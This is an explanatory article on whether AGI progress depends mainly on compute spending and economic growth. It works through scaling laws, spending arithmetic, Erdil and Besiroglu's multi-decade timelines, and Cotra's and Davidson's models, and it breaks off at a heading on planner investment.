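# Whether AGI Development Depends Mainly on Compute Investment and Economic Growth

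## What the claim says and how compute is paid for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do for pay. The companies trying to build it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train their models on very large numbers of specialised chips, whose computing power is usually called "compute". Its unit is the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation. The compute used in a training run is given in total FLOP, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. The chips cost money, as do the buildings and electricity they need. For most of a decade, forecasters have disagreed about how much of this cost private money can cover, and how much of AI's progress comes from the spending.

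One view is that private projects will be able to pay for the most advanced research only after AI has made the economy grow much faster. After that, progress toward AGI would depend mostly on how much money is spent on chips.

### Two propositions

That view joins two propositions:

- (a) Private projects can afford the most advanced AI research only after AI has caused rapid economic growth.
- (b) Further progress is then mainly a matter of how much compute money buys.

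Proposition (a) concerns budgets and the order of events, while (b) concerns what makes AI better. Either can be true without the other, though people often hold both because (b) supplies a reason for (a): if progress takes ever more compute, the cost should eventually exceed what private funders can pay. Suppose compute is all that matters, and AGI needs a hundred times more of it than today's largest models. If investors are willing to pay for that, AGI arrives in an ordinary economy, so (b) is true and (a) is false. Suppose instead that frontier research becomes so expensive that only a transformed economy can fund it, but much of the money goes to robots, laboratories and data from real workplaces, and the main obstacle is a missing idea. Then (a) is true and (b) is false.

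Authors in this debate often use "rapid growth" to mean around 30% a year, compared with a few percent now. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, a 2023 essay from a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, defines explosive growth as world output growing more than 30% a year. An economy growing 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, while one growing 30% a year doubles in about two years and eight months.

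Fast growth in AI companies' sales is different from fast economic growth. A company can multiply its revenue by drawing money away from other products while total output grows no faster than before. This matters for (a) because revenue can pay for chips whether or not the economy has sped up. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimates that another hundredfold increase in training compute, after the one expected by 2028, would cost trillions of dollars, and that developers could afford it if AI revenue reached trillions. Whether that would count for or against (a) depends on how much of the revenue came from new output.

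### What developers use compute for

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one model. Experiment compute is the computing power researchers use to test ideas before and between large training runs. Inference compute runs the trained model, for customers or for the developer's own staff.

AI companies spend only a minority of their research compute budgets on the final training runs behind their released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the estimated cost of those runs with total spending on research and development compute at three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute in 2024, and 9.6% of it went to final runs. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data and models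 the companies never released. At OpenAI's ratio, a project with a $1 billion final run would need around $10 billion of research compute in total.

These are shares of dollars. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a big run does, so their share of operations is probably lower. But dollars are the right measure of what a private project can afford. Counting only final runs can even make compute use seem to fall when it rose. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in its final run than the earlier GPT-4.5, but probably more in total, including experiments.

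Customers pay for inference, and that revenue funds the other uses of compute. Inference can also raise performance directly, because a model tends to do better when it works on a problem for longer. 80,000 Hours describes a test in which OpenAI ran its o1 model for up to 100 times longer than normal on coding problems, and accuracy kept rising. A developer with a fixed stock of chips therefore has to choose between training a better model, running experiments for the next one, and running the current one for longer or for more people.

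### Scaling laws and effective compute

The main evidence that more compute will give better AI is a set of regularities called scaling laws. Strictly, a scaling law relates a model's error in predicting its data to the resources used to train it, and the error falls smoothly as those resources grow. Scores on broad tests of ability follow a similar pattern. As a rule of thumb, capability rises with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase brings roughly the same gain. The step from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP helps about as much as the step from 10^24 to 10^25 did, but uses ten times as many operations. Steady progress from scale alone therefore requires compute to grow exponentially, which creates a funding problem.

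Training a model takes data as well as compute. The number of operations in a training run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the amount of data. According to the 2023 Epoch AI essay, which draws on work by Hoffmann and colleagues, a larger compute budget is best used by raising both at about the same rate. A hundredfold increase in compute then requires ten times the parameters and ten times the data. Because data needs grow more slowly than compute needs, the essay's forecast is that compute will become the limiting factor before data does.

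Better software changes how far a given amount of compute goes. Algorithmic progress is the fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, whether it comes from better methods or from better data. Effective compute combines the two:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gained from algorithmic progress

If a new method reaches the same result as an old one with a quarter of the operations, a run of 10^26 FLOP with the new method is equivalent to 4 × 10^26 FLOP with the old one. Growth rates multiply in the same way. With training compute growing fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, 80,000 Hours estimates that effective compute grows twelvefold a year. The efficiency figure is uncertain, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold.

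The formula also relies on an unstated assumption that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, and some methods don't. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older kind of network, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a run of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The gain from a scale-dependent innovation like this grows with the size of the run, so part of what looks like progress in methods appears only when somebody pays for a larger run.

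That makes proposition (b) a little less clear. Money can also buy algorithmic progress, by funding larger runs that make a known method worthwhile and experiments that uncover new methods. Someone who attributes half of all progress to algorithms may still think that most progress depends on compute.

### Spending, prices and the size of the economy

The compute a developer buys in a year equals the dollars it spends times the compute each dollar buys. The second factor is price-performance. It follows that

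growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

where each growth figure is the factor by which the quantity multiplies in a year. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*, a forecasting tool, has this structure: investment and price-performance give the physical FLOP available in each year, and an adjustment for algorithmic progress turns physical into effective FLOP.

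An invented example shows how much the growth of compute depends on the first factor, spending. A company spends $10 billion on compute this year and doubles its budget annually, while price-performance rises 1.4-fold a year. Its compute grows 2 × 1.4 = 2.8-fold a year, so a thousandfold rise takes log(1000) / log(2.8), or about 6.7 years. If the company freezes its budget, compute grows only 1.4-fold a year, and the same rise takes about 20.5 years. The table adds two cases in between, in which the budget grows as fast as the economy.

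| Budget | Yearly growth in compute | Years to a thousandfold rise | Budget at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 2.8× | 6.7 | about $1.05 trillion |
| Grows with an economy at 30% a year | 1.82× | 11.5 | about $206 billion |
| Grows with an economy at 3% a year | 1.44× | 18.9 | about $17 billion |
| Frozen | 1.4× | 20.5 | $10 billion |

The top row is the fastest and also the one that can't continue. A budget of $1.05 trillion is about 1% of everything the world produces in a year. Doubling every year for another 6.7 years would take it to roughly $110 trillion, close to all of current world output. Well before that, spending reaches the largest share of the economy that anyone will devote to it, and from then on it can grow only as fast as the economy does. The size of the economy matters to the argument because it limits spending in this way.

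Once spending has hit the ceiling, economic growth of 30% a year instead of 3% would cut the wait for the next thousandfold rise in compute from about 19 years to under 12. Compute would still grow more slowly than it did when budgets were doubling every year, and matching that pace would require the economy to double every year.

Real markets differ from this example. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips have historically provided about 30% more compute per dollar each year, slightly less than the 40% assumed above. Prices can also rise temporarily, as in early 2026, when tight supply raised the hourly rent of AI chips by some 30%. But the formula covers only new purchases, and because chips last for years, a developer's total stock can keep growing long after its spending levels off.

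### How the argument began

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) made the growth of compute a public topic. It found that the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. That compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew about tenfold a year. If it had doubled every two years, the pace of Moore's law for computer chips, it would have grown sevenfold. OpenAI attributed most of the difference to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. It said cost would eventually limit the trend, but the largest runs then used hardware worth only single-digit millions of dollars, and the world was spending about $1 trillion a year on hardware of all kinds.

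Two months later, in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Ryan Carey (2018) estimated when the limit would arrive. Carey assumed that compute was growing about tenfold a year while its price fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Starting from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, the cost would reach $200 billion in five to six years. That is 1% of US output, comparable to peak spending on the Manhattan Project. A private company with $20 billion to spend could keep up for only about four years. Hardware a thousand times cheaper than expected would extend the trend by only three or four years. Continuing the trend much beyond a decade would require economic output to grow tenfold or more every year, and Carey could imagine only extremely powerful AI causing such growth. This exception to the forecast contains much of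 proposition (a).

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, reviewed 70 years of work on chess, Go, speech and vision. He found that programs built on researchers' own knowledge of a subject repeatedly lost to search and learning, general methods that could use more computation. This is a strong form of proposition (b), but the essay credits the falling price of computation and doesn't mention rising budgets. If Sutton is right, compute decides the outcome and an economic boom isn't necessary, though a field that relied on falling prices alone would wait two decades for each thousandfold rise in compute, as the bottom row of the table shows.

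In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) extended OpenAI's compute trend at the cloud prices of the time and found that a single training run would cost more than annual US GDP by June 2026. If the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, the date would move only to May 2027. They concluded that the trend would break and might already have broken, since GPT-3, the best-known language model of 2020, had used less than a fifth of the compute expected from the trend at its release date. They expected progress to come increasingly from better algorithms, more efficient hardware and narrower applications, and did not say it must wait for the world to get richer. That position is close to denying (b).

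The replies were right about the trend. By the end of June 2026, no training run had cost anything close to a national income, and Epoch AI puts the growth of training compute for leading language models at four to five times a year, about half the old pace. The replies are weaker support for (a). AI still improved enormously despite the slower growth, and private companies could afford more than it seemed in 2018. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone was spending nearly $40 billion a year on compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, although that sum covers every use and Carey's $20 billion was for one experiment. Epoch AI now makes the same kind of argument at a larger scale, that compute at the top developers can't keep quadrupling for long unless AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

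### The main positions

Some people expect economic transformation to come before AGI. They think the final stage of AGI development will cost more than investors can raise in an economy growing a few percent a year, so AI must first spread and raise growth. Others think private capital is enough, because AI revenue and investors' expectations can sustain enough spending to reach AGI before growth statistics show any change. A third group expects a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve the software so quickly that progress accelerates on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Some researchers believe current methods are wasteful and that a better learning algorithm could reach AGI with few chips and an ordinary budget.

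## The view that AI must transform the economy first

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett have made the most detailed argument that AI must spread through the economy before its progress can speed up much. They expect AI to take over ordinary work in every sector, and economic growth to become explosive after that. All three were researchers at Epoch AI until 2025, when they left to start Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

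Their main text on timing is Erdil's April 2025 essay, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*. It gives a median of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated, meaning that AI can do any job a person could do entirely at a computer. This milestone is close to AGI, and most people in the field expected it sooner, often within ten years.

### Extrapolating Nvidia's revenue

People who forecast AGI within a few years often extrapolate from how impressive AI models have become. Erdil objects that nobody knows how impressive a model has to be before it can do every remote job, and prefers to extrapolate from revenue. He uses the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, because it comes from many kinds of buyer and the company reports it every quarter.

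The extrapolation ends at the total yearly wages for jobs that people can do from home. Workers receive around 60% of US GDP, and these jobs account for 46% of US wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The US produces about a quarter of world output, so multiplying by four gives $30 trillion worldwide. Erdil lowers this to $20 trillion because a smaller share of work in other countries can be done remotely. For comparison, Mechanize puts all the world's wages at around $60 trillion, according to Fortune.

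If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at a constant percentage rate, roughly doubling every year, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 revenue had risen in a straight line, with each quarter adding about $20 billion to the annual total. At that pace, reaching $20 trillion would take about 250 years. Erdil thinks the first estimate is too optimistic and the second far too pessimistic.

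Erdil uses the dotcom boom as his precedent for a slowdown. Internet companies' combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion. By his count, it has doubled at most twice more since 2000, after adjusting for inflation. He therefore assumes that the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

To see how much depends on that 30%, suppose revenue has to double seven times to reach the end point, and the first doubling takes a year.

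| Fall in the growth rate at each doubling | Years for seven doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 20% | 15 |
| 30% | 26 |
| 50% (straight-line growth) | 127 |

Erdil writes that any slowdown would give a multi-decade forecast, so the exact figure affects the date but not the conclusion. On this arithmetic that is wrong, because a 10% fall gives about ten years. A multi-decade forecast requires a sharp slowdown, and the evidence for one was a single precedent and about two years of Nvidia's accounts. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* puts the burden of proof on people who expect revenue growth to slow dramatically. It argues that customers who use AI every day are unlikely to be wrong about its value, and that hype explains valuations better than it explains sales. Erdil does leave some room for revenue growth continuing, with a 30% chance of full automation within ten years.

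A commenter on Sharmake's repost of the essay raised a different problem: Nvidia's revenue measures the resources going into AI, not the work AI does. Chip sales could reach trillions of dollars on investors' hopes alone. This weakens the forecast of automation. It also matters for proposition (a), because chip sales directly measure how much compute people are paying for. If sales can keep doubling while AI automates little, funding for compute can grow before any economic boom.

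### Moravec's paradox and the cost of an AI worker

Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that many things people find hard, such as long calculations or chess, are easy for computers, while things nearly everyone can do, such as picking up a cup, have proved very hard to automate. In *AGI is still 30 years away*, a 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Erdil and Besiroglu, Besiroglu gives the usual evolutionary explanation. Evolution has shaped movement and perception for a very long time, but advanced language is perhaps 100,000 years old and chess is far younger. Evolution has had little time to make people good at these newer skills, so machines quickly surpass people at them.

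The range of human skill at a task gives a rough measure of how far evolution optimised people for it. In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, Erdil points out that computers needed about 100,000 times more compute to go from average club player to world champion at chess. Human brains differ little in size or energy use, so a gap that wide suggests that evolution never optimised people for chess. People differ much less at running or handling objects, which suggests that evolution brought almost everyone close to what a brain and body can do. If so, a machine has to be very good at these tasks to match an ordinary person.

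Erdil and Barnett are therefore unimpressed by progress in mathematics and competitive programming. Employers pay mostly for common skills, like carrying out a plan and changing it when something goes wrong. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described future AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacentre". But Barnett said on Epoch AI's podcast that he expects most of its value to come from very ordinary labour. Mathematics is one of perhaps hundreds of inputs to new technology, so automating it alone wouldn't raise growth much. Even spectacular mathematical results are therefore little evidence against their view. Reliable work in messy surroundings would be much stronger evidence. Researchers have tried to measure it with simulated vending machines and with a real café and shop run by AI. In August 2026, 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* still listed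 the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

Moravec's paradox also affects how much compute an AI worker needs. According to Erdil, computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at searching for sources and writing reports, as OpenAI's Deep Research tool does. The advantage shrinks on tasks that evolution prepared people for. Erdil therefore assumes that AI able to do all remote work will at first need at least as much inference compute as the brains it replaces.

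From this he estimates when AI could take over. If price-performance keeps improving at its present rate, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10^20 FLOP in 20 years. Suppose the world then spends $10 trillion a year on datacentre compute:

3 × 10^20 FLOP per dollar × $10^13 per year = 3 × 10^33 FLOP per year

A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so this comes to roughly 10^26 FLOP per second. If a human brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10^24, and the datacentres would perform a little over ten times as much. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's datacentre chips together supplied about 4 × 10^21 FLOP per second, or about as much as four million brains.

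Matching all human brains requires 2,000 times the computing power of late 2024, which would take 11 years rather than 20 if the total doubled every year. The estimate also assumes AI does everybody's work. The chips of late 2024 already match about four million brains, far more than the number of people who do AI research. If AI could do research as efficiently as a brain, those chips would be enough to run the researchers, and any shortage would be of something other than chips.

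Erdil adds that in early 2025 AI earned only about $10,000 a year for each high-end Nvidia chip, close to world output per person, and that revenue per chip hadn't risen since ChatGPT came out. He concludes that AI was not yet far more productive than a typical worker. But competition between sellers keeps the price of computing near its cost, even if buyers gain much more from it, so revenue per chip is weak evidence about productivity.

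### Why a datacentre of AI researchers would not be enough

Suppose an AI company automated research by running a million simulated researchers. It would have far more research effort, but the same chips for experiments and the same data. Erdil and his colleagues think these inputs are complements, meaning that more of one helps little when another is short. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Erdil compares this to an army with excellent leadership and only 100 soldiers.

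Progress in software would then slow down because developers would lack compute for experiments. Erdil also thinks most of the important software innovations work only at large scale, which is the pattern Gundlach and colleagues measured in the transformer. If so, a developer that can't enlarge its training runs will find fewer improvements and gain less from those it finds. As indirect evidence, Besiroglu says in the interview that the main innovations have come from laboratories with many chips, and that several of them, including the transformer, were ways to use hardware more fully. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with less compute. Erdil answered that a badly run laboratory can waste its chips, so either input can be the limiting one. He also said nobody has run the experiment that would settle the question, in which the whole industry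 has to work with 30 times less compute.

Data is the other shortage. Today's models learned from text that people had put on the internet over about 30 years for other reasons. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu argue in *How to fully automate software engineering* (2025) that all the text that existed in 1980 wouldn't have been nearly enough to train GPT-4, even with enough compute. They think AI lacks workplace skills for the same reason. In their account, developers would train models first on records of professionals at work, then by trial and error in simulated workplaces, and eventually on the job. Coding is easy to practise by trial and error because software can test the result, but a model's understanding of a vague customer request is much harder to grade. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu therefore expect people to keep working as software engineers until late in the process, probably after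 AI has taken over a large share of other office work.

On this view, chips depend on a global supply chain of materials and machines, and much of the missing data will come from AI working in real jobs. Simulated researchers in one datacentre can't produce either. A fast-growing economy can, by building more chip factories and power plants and putting AI to work in more places. For this reason Besiroglu dislikes the term "intelligence explosion". In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview he compares it to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", when farming, transport, law, finance and cities all changed together.

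Besiroglu also argues from affordability, which is the closest these authors come to proposition (a). In the decade or so since AlexNet, training compute grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten). AI gained about three large abilities in that time (playing complex games, using language, and reasoning), or one for every three orders of magnitude. Besiroglu thinks compute can grow by three or four more orders before data centres, chip factories and power plants take up a sizeable share of world output. At the recent growth rate of four to five times a year, that would take about five or six years and be enough for one more large ability. But AI may still need several, such as staying coherent over very long tasks, acting independently, and understanding images and sound as well as people do.

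The count is rough, because grouping the past abilities differently would give a different rate. But it raises the right question, which is whether the abilities AI still lacks cost more than an ordinary economy can afford.

Erdil doesn't claim much certainty. He gives about a 10% chance that, in the next decade, algorithmic progress will run ten times faster for at least a few consecutive months while the stock of compute no more than doubles. He calls his arguments against this "not very strong", and if they fail, he thinks such an episode is about as likely as not. These figures imply roughly a one-in-five chance that the arguments fail, which is low for arguments he considers not very strong.

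### Why growth would then become explosive

Some people expect AGI to take decades but also expect the economy to double every few years once it arrives. Their reasoning draws on a standard idea in growth theory. An economy can invest its output in more machines but not in more people, so a shortage of workers eventually holds growth back. AI workers would remove that limit, because output could pay for more AI workers, who would produce more output. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) describes this as labour becoming "accumulable".

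Their first model treats AI workers as a form of capital:

output = A × K^β

K is the stock of capital, including computers, and A is the level of technology. The exponent β gives the response of output to capital, so if β is 1, doubling the capital doubles the output. Investment in research raises A, although each advance is harder to find than the last. The ratio λ/φ measures the returns to that research, as the number of doublings of technology from each doubling of research input. Growth keeps accelerating if

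λ/φ + β > 1

Erdil and Besiroglu use a λ/φ of 0.32, taken from work on the US economy by Bloom and colleagues. The condition then holds for any β above 0.68. An economy that could copy all its factories and workers would have a β of about 1, well above this threshold.

A second model has no technological progress at all. Growth still exceeds 30% a year if the cost of an AI worker is low enough:

cost per AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

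Here s is the share of output the economy saves and invests. At 2023 hardware prices, a dollar bought about 2 × 10^18 FLOP per year, and a brain performs about 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, so an AI as efficient as a brain would cost around $15,000. At that cost, the economy has to invest 20% of its output, which is a normal rate for a Western country. At $60,000, the required share would be 53%. Explosive growth therefore depends on cheap AI labour as well as capable AI, and the first systems to do every remote job might be too expensive. The delay could be short, because if a dollar buys 30% more compute each year, a fourfold difference in cost disappears in a little over five years.

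Erdil and Besiroglu review nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and shortages of land and energy, and conclude that they don't rule it out. They think widespread automation followed by explosive growth is about as likely as not this century. Barnett said on the Epoch AI podcast that he was 70% to 80% sure that human-level AI running at 10^15 FLOP per second would lead to growth above 30% a year.

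Many economists expect far less growth from AI. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) explains that they think output depends on its "weak links", the tasks that remain slow after AI has sped up the others. On this basis, the economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti estimate that AI will raise output by about 4% by 2040, and that a growth explosion might become visible only after 2100. If they are right and AGI cannot come before a boom, then AGI is most of a century away.

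### What the conclusion depends on

Proposition (a) is stronger than anything Erdil's forecasts imply. On the Epoch AI podcast, he expected AI to be able to do any remote job in about 30 years, and growth to exceed 5% for a couple of consecutive years in about 35 years. In this forecast, AGI arrives first, while the economy is still growing at roughly its present rate. Similarly, in the essay, the great acceleration begins only after AI has automated much of the economy, and Erdil says the acceleration therefore does little to bring forward the full automation of remote work.

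To get from his argument to proposition (a), four further things have to be true:

- The abilities still missing must require more compute and data than an ordinary economy can pay for.
- Better software must not close the gap.
- AI that automates only part of the economy must earn too little to pay for the rest.
- Investors must be unwilling to pay in advance.

Besiroglu's count of abilities supports the first of these, and the argument about complementary inputs supports the second. The third looks weak on Erdil's own figures. If AI revenue reached $5 trillion a year, a quarter of his end point, and developers spent a fifth of it on research compute, they would be spending $1 trillion a year, 200 times what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. If the whole $5 trillion were new output and took eight years to appear, it would add about half a percentage point to the yearly growth of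 a $110 trillion world economy. Buyers would gain more than they paid, so the true effect could be several times larger, but growth would still be far below 30%. AI companies could therefore have research budgets of this size long before an economic boom, provided that AI was doing paid work in a large part of the economy.

Investors have also been willing to spend before the revenue arrives. Spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. *GATE* (2025), an economic model that Epoch AI published while Erdil was making his case, likewise simulates investment instead of fixing it beforehand. Erdil could reply that dotcom investors also paid in advance, until they lost confidence. Expectations can bring spending forward by some years, but the revenue has to arrive eventually.

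The central inference also has a gap, because the industries that must grow along with research need not make up the whole economy. Erdil accepts this in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, saying the smallest set of industries that could sustain the feedback loop might be "much smaller than the entire world", though probably larger than a single manufacturing city. He still expects broad automation because it would be more efficient and very profitable. That is a prediction about companies' choices, and a company or government in a hurry might choose differently.

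Mechanize's own business shows that developers can buy some of the missing data early. The company sells AI laboratories simulated workplaces where models attempt tasks and are graded. Erdil and colleagues, who have a commercial interest in the claim, describe the shortage of these simulations as the next severe bottleneck. If enough of them can replace experience in real jobs, developers won't have to wait for AI to be used throughout the economy.

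### How the forecasts have moved

People can agree with Erdil about how AI will change the economy and still disagree with him about when. Barnett agrees with most of his view, but on the Epoch AI podcast he expected growth above 5% in 10 to 15 years, while Erdil expected it in 35. Erdil's own estimates for remote work have also varied, from about 40 years in 2023 to about 30 on the podcast and about 20 in the essay, both in 2025.

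He had moved toward earlier dates mainly because of revenue. In 2023 he thought the leading AI companies might take ten years to reach annual revenue of $30 billion to $100 billion. By the time of the podcast, OpenAI's forecast of $100 billion by 2029 no longer looked implausible to him.

The three founders' best-known forecasts date from 2025, and other forecasters have revised theirs since. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks a group that includes Erdil and Besiroglu. It reports that everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. It also reports a similar shift between 2023 and 2025, with Besiroglu as an exception. In 2026 Mechanize was concentrating on software engineering, and its long-term goal was to automate all valuable work.

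In the 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Besiroglu said that $500 billion in OpenAI revenue would change his mind. He gave the company perhaps a 40% chance of reaching $100 billion within a few years, but said this wouldn't affect his view much.

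## Models that link compute, investment and economic growth

Besiroglu treats OpenAI's revenue as a sign of how much work AI can do. That revenue also pays for chips, so AI that does a small part of the world's work can help fund AI that does more. On a middle view, this loop would make investment, automation and economic growth rise together in the years before AGI, without requiring a finished boom or investors who pay for everything in advance. Several forecasters and economists have built models to estimate whether the loop is strong enough.

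### A ceiling on spending

The earliest of these models limits spending but has no feedback loop. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, released it in a draft report usually called Biological Anchors. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The estimates used comparisons with biology, such as the computation a brain performs in a human lifetime. Cotra then forecast when someone would be able and willing to buy that much compute.

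The forecast of spending has a simple form:

spending on the largest run = $1 billion × 2^(years since 2025 / 2), up to 1% of US GDP

In Cotra's model, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years until it reaches a ceiling of 1% of US GDP, which Cotra based on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. With US GDP at about $30 trillion in 2025, the ceiling starts at $300 billion and rises 3% a year with the economy. Spending reaches the ceiling in about 2043, at roughly $510 billion. Cotra also expected the compute a dollar buys to double every two and a half years, so the compute in the largest run grows about 1.9-fold a year before 2043 and 1.4-fold a year afterwards.

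Cotra considered using a share of world output instead, but thought global coordination would probably stay weaker than coordination within something the size of a nation. One reader objected that rich owners, out of curiosity or altruism, might spend much more on AI than a business case could justify. Cotra agreed that spending could be irrational but expected it to be too low rather than too high, because transformative AI could be more profitable than anything before it and companies can raise only so much capital.

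In this model, spending reaches a ceiling that only economic growth can raise, which is the mechanism behind proposition (a). The model has no economic boom, because it assumes GDP grows 3% a year regardless of what AI can do. Cotra's median date still fell in the early 2050s, about a decade after spending reaches the ceiling, because chips get cheaper and algorithms improve enough for private projects to succeed in an ordinary economy.

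### When reinvestment speeds up growth

If AI raises output, the ceiling rises too. That alone doesn't make growth accelerate, as a small invented example shows.

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, owns 10 units of compute, and spends a tenth of its output on more compute. Each unit costs 1 and never wears out. In the first year the economy buys 10 units, which doubles its stock to 20. AI can do only a little of the economy's work, so doubling the compute raises output by just 10%, to 110. The next year the economy buys 11 units, which brings the stock to 31. Output and spending on compute have both risen, but the annual growth of the compute stock has slowed from 100% to 55%.

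The table varies both how much output rises when compute doubles and how much more compute the same money buys in the second year.

| Rise in output when compute doubles | Rise in compute per dollar | Growth of compute, year 1 | Growth of compute, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 100% | 55% |
| 10% | 30% | 100% | 72% |
| 10% | 150% | 100% | 138% |
| 100% | none | 100% | 100% |
| 100% | 30% | 100% | 130% |

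The growth of compute speeds up if

growth in output × growth in compute per dollar > growth in compute

where each figure is again the factor by which the quantity multiplies in a year. In the bottom row, 2 × 1.3 is more than 2, so growth accelerates. AI there does nearly all the work, and output rises in step with compute. An economy in that position is already booming.

In the third row, AI still does little of the ordinary work, and output grows only 10% in the first year and about 13% in the second. Compute growth still accelerates because research has made compute so much cheaper. Chip prices alone don't fall that fast, but a 30% gain from better chips combined with a doubling of software efficiency would increase effective compute enough to have the same effect. So the loop can run mainly through the economy, which requires rapid economic growth, or mainly through research, which doesn't.

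The economy in the top row could also keep its compute doubling in the second year by raising its spending from 10% of output to 18%. AI companies have been doing something similar, but it works only until the share reaches its limit.

### Automation that speeds up research

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) added the loop to Cotra's framework. Davidson wanted to know how long takeoff would last, meaning the time AI would take to go from readily automating 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to readily automating all of them. AI can "readily" automate a task if companies could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year and there is enough compute to replace everyone who does the task. At the 20% mark, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of $100 trillion.

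Progress depends on the effective compute in the largest training run, which rises with spending, price-performance and software efficiency. Davidson's best guess is that AGI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI that can do 20% of tasks. This estimate is very uncertain, and Davidson found anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible. Davidson interpolates the compute needed for the stages in between, according to a shorter summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*. If the steps are even on a logarithmic scale, the best guess implies that each tenfold rise in effective compute adds 20 percentage points to the share of tasks AI can do.

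*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, human labour and AI, and the tasks AI can't yet do limit how much the other tasks can add to output. Part of the output of goods and services goes into more capital and chips, while research makes chips and software more efficient. The largest training run then determines how many tasks AI can take over, both in the economy and in research, and the cycle repeats.

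Davidson built the estimate up in stages, which shows what the loop contributes. In the simplest version, people do all the research. Effective compute in the largest run grows fivefold a year until developers can no longer increase the share of the world's AI chips that they put into one run, then 2.5-fold a year. Crossing the gap takes about eight years in this version and 12 in a fuller one with more bottlenecks. When AI also does part of the work, takeoff shortens to five years. Davidson then ran the model many times with different inputs and got a median of about three years, with an 80% range from ten months to twelve and a half years.

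Automation therefore saves about seven years. Davidson has said that its main effect in the model is to speed up research on hardware and software, so most of the saving doesn't come from economic growth. In the model, a shortage of physical infrastructure limits output much more than it limits research. Davidson chose parameters with this effect because he thought billions of fast, brilliant simulated minds could greatly speed up research but would find it harder to supply people with more goods and services. The model is closer to the third row of the table than to the bottom one.

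Increased spending can also close much of the gap without economic growth. If AGI turns out to be fairly easy to train, the gap is small and the largest training run will still use a small fraction of the world's chips when takeoff begins. Developers could then cross most of the gap by using a larger fraction. This explains most of the cases in which takeoff lasts less than a year.

The milestones also measure what AI could do if companies adopted it, and Davidson leaves out the delay between developing a system and using it. Suppose businesses took three years to make full use of AI at the 20% mark. Adding $10 trillion to a $100 trillion economy over three years raises growth by roughly three percentage points a year. That would about double the usual rate and be one of the largest economic changes in modern history, but growth would still be far below 30%. In the median run, AGI would already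 exist by the end of those three years.

The treatment of investment is the weakest part of the model. In reply to a reader's questions, Davidson said that the model doesn't represent companies' incentives to invest, and called this a significant weakness. Davidson instead assumes that investment rises faster once enough powerful people and organisations "wake up" to what AI can do. If AI companies captured little of the value they create, they might be unable to raise much more than $5 billion for a training run even after that point, and takeoff would be slower. The model therefore can't show whether private projects can pay for AGI, because Davidson assumes that somebody will.

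### How much a planner would invest

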